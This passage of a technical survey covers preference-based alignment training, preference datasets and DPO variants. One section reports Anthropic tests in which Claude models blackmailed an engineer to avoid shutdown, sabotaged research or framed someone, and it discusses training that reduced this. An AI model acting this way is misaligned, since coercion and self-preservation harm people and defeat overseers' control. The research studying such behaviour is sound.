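Gaps on the cooking questions stayed close to zero by the same measure, but DPO on engineering answers raised Llama's win rate on cooking questions only from 61.4% to 61.5%, compared with 54.6% to 60.7% on engineering questions. The gap was small because the model had started out better at cooking and the improvement in engineering closed that difference. A second judge, told to penalise answers in the wrong community's style, marked the DPO model down by a further 3.8 points on cooking. In one example, a cook asks whether the vegetables under a roasting turkey add flavour, and the model replies mostly about fat control, smoke and the risk of an oven fire.

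Safety was measured as the share of responses that OpenAI's moderation system did not flag. GRPO with a reward model trained on cybercrime pairs raised Llama's share only from 38.4% to 43.9% on cybercrime and from 32.9% to 39.5% on violence. Transfer to violence was weak, but the model also improved little on cybercrime itself. The labels may be part of the reason, because they record which of two responses is safer, and the safer one can still be harmful. On OLMo, KTO applied directly to the base model raised the share of safe responses to violent requests from 48.2% to 76.5%, compared with 58.1% for DPO.

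### Filling the gap with a teacher's responses

Karouzos and colleagues assume that a developer has prompts from the new domain but no preference labels there. (Distributionally robust training is meant to prepare a policy for a range of shifts without such prompts.) Their most effective remedy was pseudo-labelling, in which a larger teacher model writes a response to each new prompt. That response is labelled as chosen and the dataset's own response as rejected, without anyone comparing the two.

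To separate the teacher's quality from the value of data on the right subject, they also had the teacher respond to the Reddit posts. Llama's win rates on news were:

| Training data | Supervised training only | Supervised training and DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original Reddit data | 36.1% | 58.1% |
| Teacher's responses to Reddit posts | 44.2% | 62.9% |
| Teacher's responses to news articles | 83.4% | 78.5% |

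With DPO, a better source of responses added 4.8 points, and switching to data from the right domain added another 15.6. A tenth of the synthetic news data worked about as well as all of it, which suggests that the model needed some examples of the new task, but not many.

It is less clear whether the preference pairs themselves helped. Llama did better when trained only to imitate the teacher's news summaries than when this was followed by DPO. The win rates may also overstate the method's benefit, because the judge compares the model's output with the kind of human-written summary that the synthetic pairs always mark as worse. Training therefore rewards much the same contrast that the test measures. AI judges' known bias towards text like their own may inflate the win rates further.

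Pseudo-labelling raised Llama's safety score on violence above 95% with every method except PPO. OLMo reached 95.6% after supervised training on the teacher's responses, but adding DPO on the synthetic pairs lowered this to 63.1%. KTO and ORPO didn't cause this drop. It resembles the loss of refusals in the likelihood displacement experiments, although Karouzos and colleagues did not measure the probabilities needed to confirm that the cause was the same.

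Pseudo-labelling made the summaries less varied. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 summaries from Llama for each of 500 articles and measured variety as one minus the average similarity of the summaries' embeddings, so a score of zero means they are identical in meaning. Supervised training scored 0.46 and DPO 0.24 with Reddit data only, while the offline methods scored 0.07 to 0.08 with the teacher's news data.

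The summaries of different articles also became alike. Those of pieces about food fads, a Greek island and video technology in football all began with "The article discusses", followed by what the author argues or describes and what the article recommends. The pseudo-labelled model had learned this template from its teacher. The template appeared in about 10% of the model's summaries and 10.5% of the teacher's, but in only 0.2% of human summaries.

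This is because the same teacher model wrote every chosen response in the synthetic set, so the set fills a gap in prompts but narrows the range of responses. PPO and GRPO kept more variety (0.22 and 0.25) when they used a reward model trained on the same pairs. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the policy's own samples and the KL penalty. The samples are the more convincing explanation, because the penalty held the policy close to a model that had already learned to imitate the teacher.

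Less variety may be acceptable in news summaries, because a reader usually sees only one and the 16 summaries of an article also contradicted each other less often. The loss of variety is a serious defect in creative work. A win rate doesn't reveal it because the judge sees one fluent summary at a time. Supervised training on a mixture of Reddit and news summaries kept more variety (0.31) and reached 57.3% on news, about the same as DPO on Reddit data.

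### Chat training and agents with tools

The gap is wider when developers train a model mainly for chat and then let it act through tools. In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which models worked as agents in fictional organisations and could reach a goal, or avoid being shut down, by doing something seriously wrong. In the best-known scenario, the model discovers that an engineer is having an affair and can use this to blackmail him. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

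*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines three possible causes of this behaviour. Anthropic's alignment training might have rewarded it by accident, training for other skills might have generalised badly, or the alignment data might have had a gap. Nearly all of the alignment data for Claude 4 was ordinary chat without tool use, so in an agentic scenario the model might fall back on what it had learned in pretraining, including stories in which AIs turn on people. Kutasov and colleagues now think this gap is largely responsible.

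Anthropic's evidence is indirect but supports the same conclusion. *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, reports that misconduct fell slightly and then levelled off during a smaller version of the alignment training. It should have risen if the rewards had encouraged misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4 also sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that its training was partly tied to the character it plays in chat. Further training on made-up stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misconduct without any change to the later training data.

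Kutasov and colleagues then tried several remedies. The first four rows below give Claude Sonnet 4's average misconduct rate across three tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime).

| Added training data | Kind of training | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 million tokens of Claude declining to misbehave in similar scenarios | Supervised | 22% to 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with responses that reason about values | Supervised | About 3% |
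| A larger version of the previous set, 85 million tokens | Supervised | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | Supervised | Same improvement with 28 times less data |
| Documents about Claude's constitution, and stories about well-behaved AIs | Next-token training on documents | Blackmail from 65% to 19% |
| Unused tool definitions and more varied system prompts, added to harmful chat requests | Reinforcement learning | Small but significant gain in the speed of improvement |

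The result in the first row is hard to explain by coverage alone. Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on about 10,000 of its own transcripts, filtered so that it did the right thing in every one. The transcripts closely matched the test scenarios, yet misconduct fell by less than a third. Since the model already behaved well in 78% of cases, imitating its own good responses may have taught it little.

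To sample better responses, Kutasov and colleagues added instructions to the system prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and to oppose deception. They removed these instructions before training. The model still declined to misbehave, but its responses now included the reasons.

The advice dataset differs much more from the tests. The user has the dilemma, and the model has no tools and only has to answer well. While building this dataset, Claude rewrites each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. Leaving out this step brought misconduct back up to 19%, so the conversations helped little without the improved answers. A dataset can therefore have uninformative responses even when its situations match the tests, or responses that carry over to the tests even when its situations are distant from them. The examples need to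 share the features that determine good behaviour, and similar scenarios don't guarantee that.

Training on the advice data also gave the best results on a broader automated assessment that covered other kinds of misbehaviour, where training on imitations of the tests brought little improvement. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such imitations and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in very different situations it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Training on a known failure can thus stop the original test from detecting the wider problem. According to Anthropic, its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 have never resorted to blackmail in this test. That result is less informative about Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, the two production models trained on the imitations, than about later models.

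The tool definitions are the closest thing to a test of the original explanation, because the user's harmful request stayed the same and the tools were no help in answering it. But Kutasov and colleagues changed the system prompts at the same time, so we can't attribute the gain to the tools alone.

None of these experiments trained a policy on static preference pairs. The large reductions came from supervised fine-tuning or from training on documents, and the tool definitions were part of reinforcement learning environments. Kutasov and colleagues mention similar effects from using the same prompts in reinforcement learning, but give no figures. The results are good evidence that alignment training on chat data can fail to generalise to agentic tasks. They don't show how much a preference dataset that included tool use would have helped, or whether DPO on better-reasoned responses would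 generalise as well as supervised fine-tuning on them did.

### Whose preferences the labels record

The labels in Anthropic's helpful and harmless data come from only 115 annotators, all working in English. The published records don't show who gave which label, so a developer who suspects that these annotators are unlike the model's users can't check or reweight their labels.

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) set out to show such differences. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples meant to reflect the populations of the United States and the United Kingdom. Each participant described their background and values, then held about six conversations on subjects of their choice, some deliberately controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a sliding scale. The dataset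 contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models and links every rating to the participant's profile.

The models' ranking depended on who was asked. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, a small Llama model fell seven in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. The models are long obsolete, and some of this variation is noise, since the rankings were unstable even among random groups of 100 people. The subject of the conversation also mattered, but people disagreed even when they asked the same thing. Seven religious and seven irreligious participants wrote near-identical prompts asking whether God exists, and they still differed in which answers they preferred.

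Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues then simulated letting one group choose a model for everyone. Average satisfaction across the whole American sample tended to be higher when 100 white Americans chose than when a representative sample of 100 Americans did, but non-white participants were worse off. Such a loss may not show up in an average over all users. No choice satisfied everyone, and even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite in the opening round.

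PRISM's participants all speak English and do paid online work, and they are disproportionately white, Western and educated. PRISM was also designed to draw out disagreement, so people would probably disagree less over a spreadsheet formula than its participants did over abortion.

### How similar responses hide disagreement

Recruiting a wider range of people doesn't help if all the responses they compare are alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people want a reply that draws on their faith and others want a secular one. If every candidate reply is secular, a religious labeller still has to pick one, and the label records a preference about length or tone. The dataset then appears to show that labellers agree about whether the reply should be religious,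 although they were never given that choice.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with a nationally representative sample in each country. Participants saw everyday requests with responses written to express different values, including two contrasts from research on the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular values, and concern for security versus self-expression. People's choices varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers were secular and self-expressive. Only 41% of the participants' scores fell within the models' range.

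Sampling several answers from a model barely helped. On average, a set of four contained at least one traditional response 15% of the time. If the samples are independent and the rate is the same for every prompt, the chance $p$ that a single response is traditional follows from

$$1-(1-p)^4 = 0.15, \qquad p \approx 0.04.$$

The probability that a random pair contains one traditional response and one of another kind is then $2p(1-p)$, or about 8%. The other 92% of labels give almost no information about this preference, however many people supply them. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the choice of words more random, didn't reliably make the values expressed in the responses more varied.

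Zhang and colleagues' solution is to ask one model for four responses at once and instruct it to make them represent diverse values. Each response then makes another of the same type less likely, an approach they call negatively correlated sampling. The share of four-response sets that included a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, although the instruction didn't mention traditional values.

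To test whether models could learn from such data, they then had GPT-4o label responses to PRISM's prompts as if it consistently held one of the four values. Supervised training, DPO and GRPO barely moved Llama models towards the chosen value when the responses were ordinary samples from one model or PRISM's original responses from 21 models. When the responses were negatively correlated, the trained models beat the originals in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. Even secular and self-expressive values became easier to learn, though these were already common in ordinary samples. This is probably because most ordinary pairs lacked contrast, like the pairs of two refusals.

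The experiment isolates the effect of the responses, since the labeller and the prompts stay the same. However, the same GPT-4o judge supplied the labels and scored the results, and it applied a single value far more consistently than a person would. Most survey participants were close to the middle of both scales. The experiment therefore shows which preferences a model can learn from the data, but labels from people would probably produce smaller shifts.

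Zhang and colleagues used negatively correlated sampling to build Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. In the first turn of each conversation, this method produced three of the four responses, and the fourth was the model's ordinary answer. At least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can measure disagreement directly instead of mistaking it for noise. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM, which makes it easier to learn an individual's preferences.

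### Languages

Two-thirds of Community Alignment's comparisons are in languages other than English, compared with 1% of PRISM's and none of Anthropic's. The only other languages it covers are French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. Translating an English dataset wouldn't necessarily fill the gap for other languages, because models' default responses also differ between languages. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, models leaned less towards secular and self-expressive values in French, Italian and Portuguese than in English, and some leaned the other way in Hindi.

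Most languages lack large sets of comparisons. Lin, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, try to align models using small sets. Their method trains a starting point from which a small update on any one language's pairs should give a good model for that language, whereas ordinary multilingual training aims for one model that does well on all the languages at once. The method repeatedly makes such an update on one batch of pairs, tests the result on a fresh batch in the same language, and adjusts the starting point accordingly. With only 100 pairs in a new language, it improved win rates by up to 33.4% over standard approaches, in tests with models of 270 million and 7 billion parameters.

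The theory behind the method assumes good feature coverage in every language. A hundred pairs in a new language would not meet this assumption if their responses were nearly identical. Adding pairs from other languages would not help if the missing preference is specific to the new language's speakers.

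## Repairs that need no new preference labels

Collecting judgments on more responses is the most direct way to fill a gap in a preference dataset, but it takes time and money, and a developer who downloads a public dataset may have no labellers. Several methods therefore keep the original pairs and change how training uses them. Some change only the loss, while others also have the policy generate text during training, without any person judging it.

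### Pessimism

Many of these repairs rely on pessimism, a principle from offline reinforcement learning that training should treat a response as bad when the data leave its value uncertain. Suppose one response's estimated reward is 1.0 ± 0.1 and another's is 1.5 ± 2. A method that uses only the estimates picks the second response. A pessimistic method compares the lower ends of the two ranges, 0.9 and −0.5, and picks the first. It will sometimes miss a better response, but it avoids responses that score highly only because there is so little data about them.

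The usual KL penalty is a poor substitute because it measures distance from the reference policy rather than uncertainty. In the earlier three-response example, the third response had about 20 labels and gibberish had none, yet a policy that favoured the third response had the same KL divergence as one that sometimes wrote gibberish.

Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is too weak to stop a policy from exploiting reward errors. Wang and Ge (2026), in *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences*, argue that it is too conservative, because it ties the policy to mediocre responses in the offline data. Both can be true, because a KL penalty can penalise a well-supported improvement heavily and a rare disaster too lightly. Wang and Ge replace it with a support constraint, which limits the policy to responses supported by the offline data but lets it change their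 probabilities more freely. Human evaluators gave their system a 71.8% win rate on replies to hotel reviews. The system also used new prompts, automatically constructed preference pairs and a different training order, so that figure doesn't isolate the constraint's effect.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang and colleagues keep the penalty but change what it measures. Their chi-squared penalty is $\beta C_\pi$, where

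$$C_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

is the average density ratio introduced earlier as a measure of coverage. It is 81 for the policy that favours the third response and about $2\times10^{37}$ for the policy that sometimes writes gibberish.

The average ratio is the right quantity to penalise because it limits how far reward errors can mislead the policy. If the root-mean-square error of the reward differences is $\varepsilon$ on the reference policy's responses, then the average error on another policy's responses is at most about $\varepsilon\sqrt{C_\pi}$. Once training subtracts the penalty, the most that any policy can gain by exploiting errors is

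$$\max_{C}\big(\varepsilon\sqrt{C} - \beta C\big) = \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta},$$

however far it moves. A KL penalty gives no such limit.

Huang and colleagues build this penalty into DPO by changing one line of the loss, so a developer doesn't have to train a reward model and then run reinforcement learning with the penalty. DPO computes each implicit reward from $\log z$, where $z$ is the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's. Chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) uses $z + \log z$ and clips the difference between the two implicit rewards. The logarithm is still needed because a chi-squared penalty alone can push a response's probability to exactly zero, where the derivation that turns rewards into policies fails.

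For rewards between −1 and 1, the new formula sharply reduces how much more likely the optimal policy can make any response:

| β | Largest ratio with the KL penalty | Largest ratio with χPO's penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7.4 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | $5\times10^{8}$ | 18 |
| 0.05 | $2\times10^{17}$ | 37 |
| 0.01 | $7\times10^{86}$ | 196 |

But the same cap also limits good responses. At $\beta = 0.05$, a kind of answer that the reference policy gives 1% of the time can rise to at most 37%, and one that it gives once in 10,000 attempts stays below 0.4%.

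In return, χPO has a single-policy guarantee, which requires only best-policy coverage. For any comparison policy $\pi^*$, with $n$ preference pairs and a suitable $\beta$, the reward that χPO loses relative to $\pi^*$ is at most proportional to $\sqrt{C_{\pi^*}/n}$. The average ratio $C$ is 1 for the reference policy, so the guarantee also means that χPO can't end up much worse than its starting point, given enough pairs.

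The proof assumes that the model can represent the optimal policy for the penalised objective, and the bound grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The best $\beta$ depends on $C_{\pi^*}$, which a developer doesn't know. A default $\beta$ works for every $\pi^*$ at once, but the loss then grows with $C_{\pi^*}$ instead of with its square root. The guarantee also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that if preferences can be circular, no method can offer a guarantee of this kind, however many pairs it receives.

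They illustrate the difference from DPO with four responses. With 100 preference pairs, the numbers are as follows. The reference policy gives a safe response, worth 0.5, half of the time. It gives two rare responses 0.5% of the time each, and one of these is worth 1 and the other nothing. The remaining response is also worthless. About 13% of datasets contain neither rare response, so their labels can't show which of the two is good. Suppose that the learned reward gets them the wrong way round. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policies for that reward are:

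| Policy | Safe response | Overrated response | Average true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference policy | 50% | 0.5% | 0.26 |
| DPO | 40% | 60% | 0.20 |
| χPO | 93% | 3% | 0.47 |

DPO does worse than the reference policy and makes the safe response less likely, even though that response is the best in the data. This is another way likelihood displacement can arise. Raising $\beta$ to about 0.22 would bring DPO's reward up to 0.42, so Huang and colleagues need a more elaborate example to rule out every value of $\beta$.

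They also trained Pythia-1B on the TL;DR data and had GPT-4o judge the summaries. These are the average win rates over three runs:

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With the usual DPO settings (first row), the difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise. χPO does better when training runs too long or the penalty is too weak, though it still loses 8.5 points after four passes at $\beta = 0.05$. Tuning mistakes do much less harm with χPO, but a developer who had tuned DPO well would have gained little from switching.

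### A supervised loss on the chosen responses

A simpler repair supplements the DPO loss with ordinary supervised training on the chosen responses. Developers were already doing this when *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) showed that it can be a form of pessimism. The paper's theoretical method scores each policy with an adversarial reward model, which gives the policy as little reward as possible relative to a baseline while still fitting the labels reasonably well. This model can lower the rewards of responses outside the data without fitting any label worse, so a policy that favours those responses scores poorly.

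Searching for a new adversary for every policy would be impractical. Liu and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the search reduces to one loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + \eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big].$$

Here $\eta$ sets the strength of the supervised term, and the chosen responses serve as the baseline. The supervised term addresses a problem with DPO's loss, which depends only on margins. In Xu and colleagues' example, where the only preference label is A over B, the term rules out policies that give probability to C, because it is lowest when A has all of the probability.

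Raising DPO's $\beta$ doesn't have this effect. In each update, $\beta$ changes how strongly a pair pushes the two responses apart, but not the direction of the push. The supervised term adds a push towards the chosen response. Liu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter Zephyr models with this term, one on UltraFeedback, and both scored higher than their DPO counterparts on the chat benchmarks MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0.

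Huang and colleagues dispute the theory. The reduction to a single loss works if the set of possible reward functions is convex, meaning that it contains the averages of its members. Their four-response example has two candidate reward functions, which disagree only about which rare response is good. Their policies give the safe response the same probability, so if the dataset contains neither rare response, the supervised term has the same value for both policies and can't favour the right one. The average of the two functions would give both rare responses a middling reward, and its policy would choose the safe response 97% of the time. The supervised term would favour that policy, but the set doesn't include the average function.

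Language models don't satisfy the convexity condition, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. The supervised term may still be useful in practice, since a large network is far more flexible than a choice between two reward functions.

The supervised term has a drawback when the chosen response isn't very good. In Song and colleagues' example where the best response is missing from the data, the optimal policy gives the chosen response a probability of only 1.1%, but a supervised loss pulls the policy back towards that response. The term may also be a crude remedy for displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* notes that Razin and colleagues got better results by filtering out pairs of similar responses than by adding supervised training.

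### Reward distillation and robust training

A label records which response won but not by how much. If each pair has only one label, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so nothing in the loss says when to stop. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, take the target from a separate reward model instead. The policy learns to match the difference between that model's scores:

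$$\big(m_\theta - [r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)]\big)^2.$$

If the reward model scores the chosen response one point above the rejected one, the distillation loss is lowest at a margin of exactly 1. At $\beta = 0.1$, this means the two log-ratios should differ by 10. Distillation sets the size of the margin, but both responses can still become less likely together, as in DPO. It also passes on the reward model's mistakes.

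Distributionally robust training deals with a different weakness. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the dataset, whereas robust training minimises the worst average loss over a set of similar datasets that the model might face in use. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, apply this idea to DPO. They model three kinds of shift, each with its own adjustable limit, and test a fourth case in which all three occur together:

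- In a group shift, the mix of groups changes. Training gives more weight to groups on which the policy currently has a high loss.
- In a prompt shift, people phrase requests differently. Training changes the numerical representation of each prompt in the direction that hurts the policy most, and then trains on the altered version.
- In a preference shift, the same two responses get different labels. Training assumes that up to a fraction $\rho$ of the labels could flip.

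The assumption about flipped labels adds $\rho\max(m_\theta, 0)$ to the loss for each pair. If $\rho$ is below one half, the loss is lowest at a margin of $\log[(1-\rho)/\rho]$ instead of at infinity. At $\rho = 0.05$ this margin is 2.94, which corresponds to a 95% chance that a labeller prefers the chosen response.

Jian and Yang built their main test from a dataset of emotional text. They simulated the shifts by changing the proportions of six automatically formed groups, replacing words in prompts with synonyms, and blending two reward functions. These are the results for Qwen2.5-0.5B, measured as accuracy on preference pairs:

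| Test | DPO, average | TPO, average | DPO, worst group | TPO, worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No shift | 86.9% | 87.0% | 77.8% | 85.1% |
| Group shift | 81.8% | 84.6% | 76.2% | 81.7% |
| Prompt shift | 83.2% | 85.5% | 77.0% | 82.6% |
| Preference shift | 82.9% | 85.4% | 78.2% | 82.3% |
| All three | 82.6% | 85.3% | 76.4% | 79.9% |

The changes to the prompts account for most of the gain. Alone, they reached 84.4% in the combined test, while reweighting groups alone reached 82.1%, slightly below DPO.

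These figures measure how well the trained model ranks existing pairs, which Rafailov and colleagues found to be a poor guide to what a DPO-trained model writes. Jian and Yang also tested Llama models on six general benchmarks. The clearest gain was in following instructions, where the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 75.4 to 79.6. Most other scores barely changed.

TPO keeps the response pairs fixed by design, so it offers no protection when the policy starts writing new kinds of response. It can also only reweight the groups already in the dataset, so if no religious labellers contributed, it can't recover their preferences.

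### HyPO: fresh responses without labels

None of the methods so far checks what the policy writes during training. The forward KL divergence can miss leakage because it averages $\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta)$ over the reference policy's responses, which also means that computing it requires no new text from the trained policy. The leaked policy in the earlier example mostly writes gibberish, but its forward divergence is only 1, while its reverse divergence is 57.6.

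Song and colleagues describe the methods of Liu and Fisch as adding a forward KL term to DPO. Their own method, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), adds the reverse divergence instead. The aim is to give DPO the limit on reverse divergence that reinforcement learning gets from bounded rewards. Ideally, one would discard every policy above the limit and run DPO on the rest. That isn't feasible with a language model, so HyPO subtracts $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the objective, where the developer chooses $\lambda$. Each training step has four parts:

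1. Take a batch of preference pairs from the static dataset and compute the usual DPO loss.
2. Take prompts from the same dataset and have the current policy write a response to each. Nobody labels these responses, and no reward model scores them.
3. Estimate the reverse KL divergence by averaging the log-ratio of the current policy to the reference policy over the new responses.
4. Update the policy to reduce the DPO loss and the estimated divergence together.

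The update needs some care because the responses come from the policy that it changes. Differentiating the log-ratio on these samples achieves nothing, since that gradient averages to zero over a policy's own responses. HyPO treats each log-ratio as a fixed weight and multiplies it by the gradient of the response's log-probability:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big].$$

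If the reference policy gives the gibberish a probability of $10^{-40}$, each gibberish sample in the leakage example has a weight of about 92, and each sample of A or B has a weight of −1. The update therefore strongly lowers the probability of the gibberish and slightly raises the probabilities of A and B. The DPO loss contributes nothing to this update, because the leaked policy already minimises it.

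Song and colleagues compared the two methods on the TL;DR data, with one pass over the pairs and three runs for each setting:

| Pythia model | Method | GPT-4 win rate | Learned reward | Reverse KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.17% | 0.16 | 44.90 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.44% | 0.37 | 27.07 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.39% | 2.43 | 68.95 |
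| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.50% | 2.51 | 48.98 |

The divergence fell by 40% for the smaller model and 29% for the larger one. The improvement in win rate is clear for the larger model, but for the smaller one it is only about twice its standard error, which leaves some doubt with only three runs. The larger model's learned reward hardly changed, even though its win rate under the judge improved.

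In a second test, they trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback:

| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | Average of five knowledge and reasoning tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before preference training | 8.10 | 26.0% | 65.07 |
| DPO | 7.75 | 28.4% | 65.34 |
| HyPO | 8.09 | 30.7% | 65.51 |

HyPO did better than DPO in every column. But on MT-Bench, which includes follow-up questions, it only avoided the drop in score that DPO caused. Both methods lowered the score on grade-school mathematics by about a point.

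Song and colleagues also trained the 2.8-billion-parameter summariser for five passes over the data to see whether HyPO reduces overfitting. On 300 validation examples, HyPO stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO did. They reported only this divergence, not win rates, so the test does not show whether HyPO also produced better summaries. Huang and colleagues' results for repeated passes are more informative about quality, although they concern χPO.

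HyPO's win rates remained below those published for PPO in the same summarisation set-up. Both methods generate new responses during training, but HyPO uses them only to compute the KL penalty, whereas PPO also scores them with a reward model. HyPO therefore needs neither a reward model nor a value network. But it must generate text at every step, so it saves less computation than DPO. It also shares the weakness of KL divergence as a form of pessimism.

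### Dataset resets and step-size control

Fresh responses can also make better use of the good answers already in a dataset. PPO normally starts every response from the prompt, so if the policy seldom writes a good opening, it rarely explores what follows one. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (Chang and Zhan, 2024) instead starts some responses partway through an answer from the dataset. For the flea post, training could take the first few words of the summary that the labeller preferred, let the policy write the rest, and have the reward model score the result. If the policy produces such an opening once in 100 attempts, a reset saves about 99 attempts.

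This method needs a reward model trained on the static pairs, but no new human labels. Chang and Zhan prove that it can do at least as well as any policy that the dataset covers, a guarantee much like the one for χPO. Its responses had higher GPT-4 win rates than those of PPO and DPO on the TL;DR and Anthropic data. HyPO performed worse than PPO, so the reward model's scores are probably worth the extra work. But the scores still come from the original comparisons, so overoptimisation remains a risk.

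ComPO, from *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, uses unlabelled responses more sparingly. It is designed for pairs of responses with similar probabilities under the reference policy. For these pairs, it makes many small random changes to the model's output layer instead of computing a gradient. It checks whether each change makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, then combines the results into an update direction. This avoids rewarding a larger margin when both responses are becoming less likely.

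In the 2026 online version, the policy also writes new responses. If their average log-ratio per token, $\hat d$, exceeds a threshold $\tau$, ComPO reduces the step size from $\gamma$ to

$$\frac{\gamma}{1+\rho(\hat d-\tau)},$$

where $\rho$ is a constant that sets how strongly drift slows training. The static pairs still determine the direction of every update. A smaller step can slow a policy that is drifting, but it can't bring the policy back as HyPO's penalty can.

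These are the length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Model | DPO | With offline ComPO | With step-size control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 15.28% | 16.20% | 17.43% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 11.72% | 12.35% | 12.70% |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 38.30% | 40.00% | 42.07% |

Step-size control helped all three models, but the gains were small. When the same team repeated ComPO runs on a Mistral model, this measure had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, so Llama's improvement of 0.35 could easily be noise. The most striking gain was on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, where Gemma's win rate rose from 57.7% to 63.3%. The accompanying theorem covers a stricter version that rejects any update that would exceed a fixed KL limit, but it doesn't apply to the step-size rule used in the experiments.

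### What these repairs can't recover

Huang and colleagues ask whether overoptimisation happens because static data contain too little information or because algorithms use that information badly. Their four-response example has both problems. DPO does worse than the reference policy even though the data are sufficient to identify the safe response, and a better objective prevents this. But one of the rare responses is worth twice as much as the safe one, and nothing in the dataset shows which. If the two rare responses swapped values, the same labels would be just as likely, so no method that uses only those labels can do well in both cases.

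Unlabelled responses don't remove this limit, because they show what the policy writes and how far it has moved, but not whether people would like the result. HyPO's penalty depends on how likely a response is under the reference policy, whatever its quality. If the reference policy produces a particular unjudged response a third of the time, moving all the probability to that response gives a divergence of only 1.1, even if the response is terrible. A brilliant response with a reference probability of $10^{-40}$ is penalised as much as equally unlikely gibberish.

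In Huang and colleagues' example, a majority vote over just 25 newly labelled comparisons between the two rare responses would identify the better one more than 99% of the time. A policy that then always gave that response would earn 1 instead of about 0.5. But the reference policy produces this pair only about once in 20,000 random draws, so a developer would have to seek it out.

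## Collecting new labels during training

A few new labels can settle questions that no amount of static data can. In the earlier example, the leaked DPO policy writes the unjudged response C 63% of the time, so about 47 of every 100 pairs sampled from it compare C with A or B. If C is gibberish, labellers will reject it in nearly all of those pairs, and the next update can make it rare. More pairs from the original source would almost never include C.

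### The loop, step by step

Methods that collect labels during training mostly repeat the same steps:

1. Train a policy on the static pairs, along with a reward model if the method uses one.
2. Have the current policy write two or more responses to each of a set of prompts.
3. Get a preference label for each pair of responses, from people or from a model.
4. Update the reward model, the policy or both.
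5. Go back to step 2 with the new policy.

*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) describes a batch version, in which the developer collects many labelled pairs before each update because updating a language model is expensive. At the other extreme, each training step uses newly labelled pairs.

New labels counter the problem described earlier, in which the policy produces responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes that retraining on new human labels is effective but slow and expensive.

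Developers differ in how much preference data they keep from earlier rounds. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a family of open models, describes both main options. Meta trained each new reward model on all the preference data collected so far, but used only the latest batches for DPO. Old comparisons remain useful for training a reward model because it may have to score many kinds of response. DPO trains the policy directly on the responses in its pairs, and Meta wanted these to resemble the current policy's output.

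The developer also has to choose a reference policy for each round. Keeping the original one limits the total drift. Resetting it to the latest policy allows the same amount of drift again. Suppose that every round finds the exact optimum for an unchanged reward $r$ and then uses the result as the next reference. After $T$ rounds,

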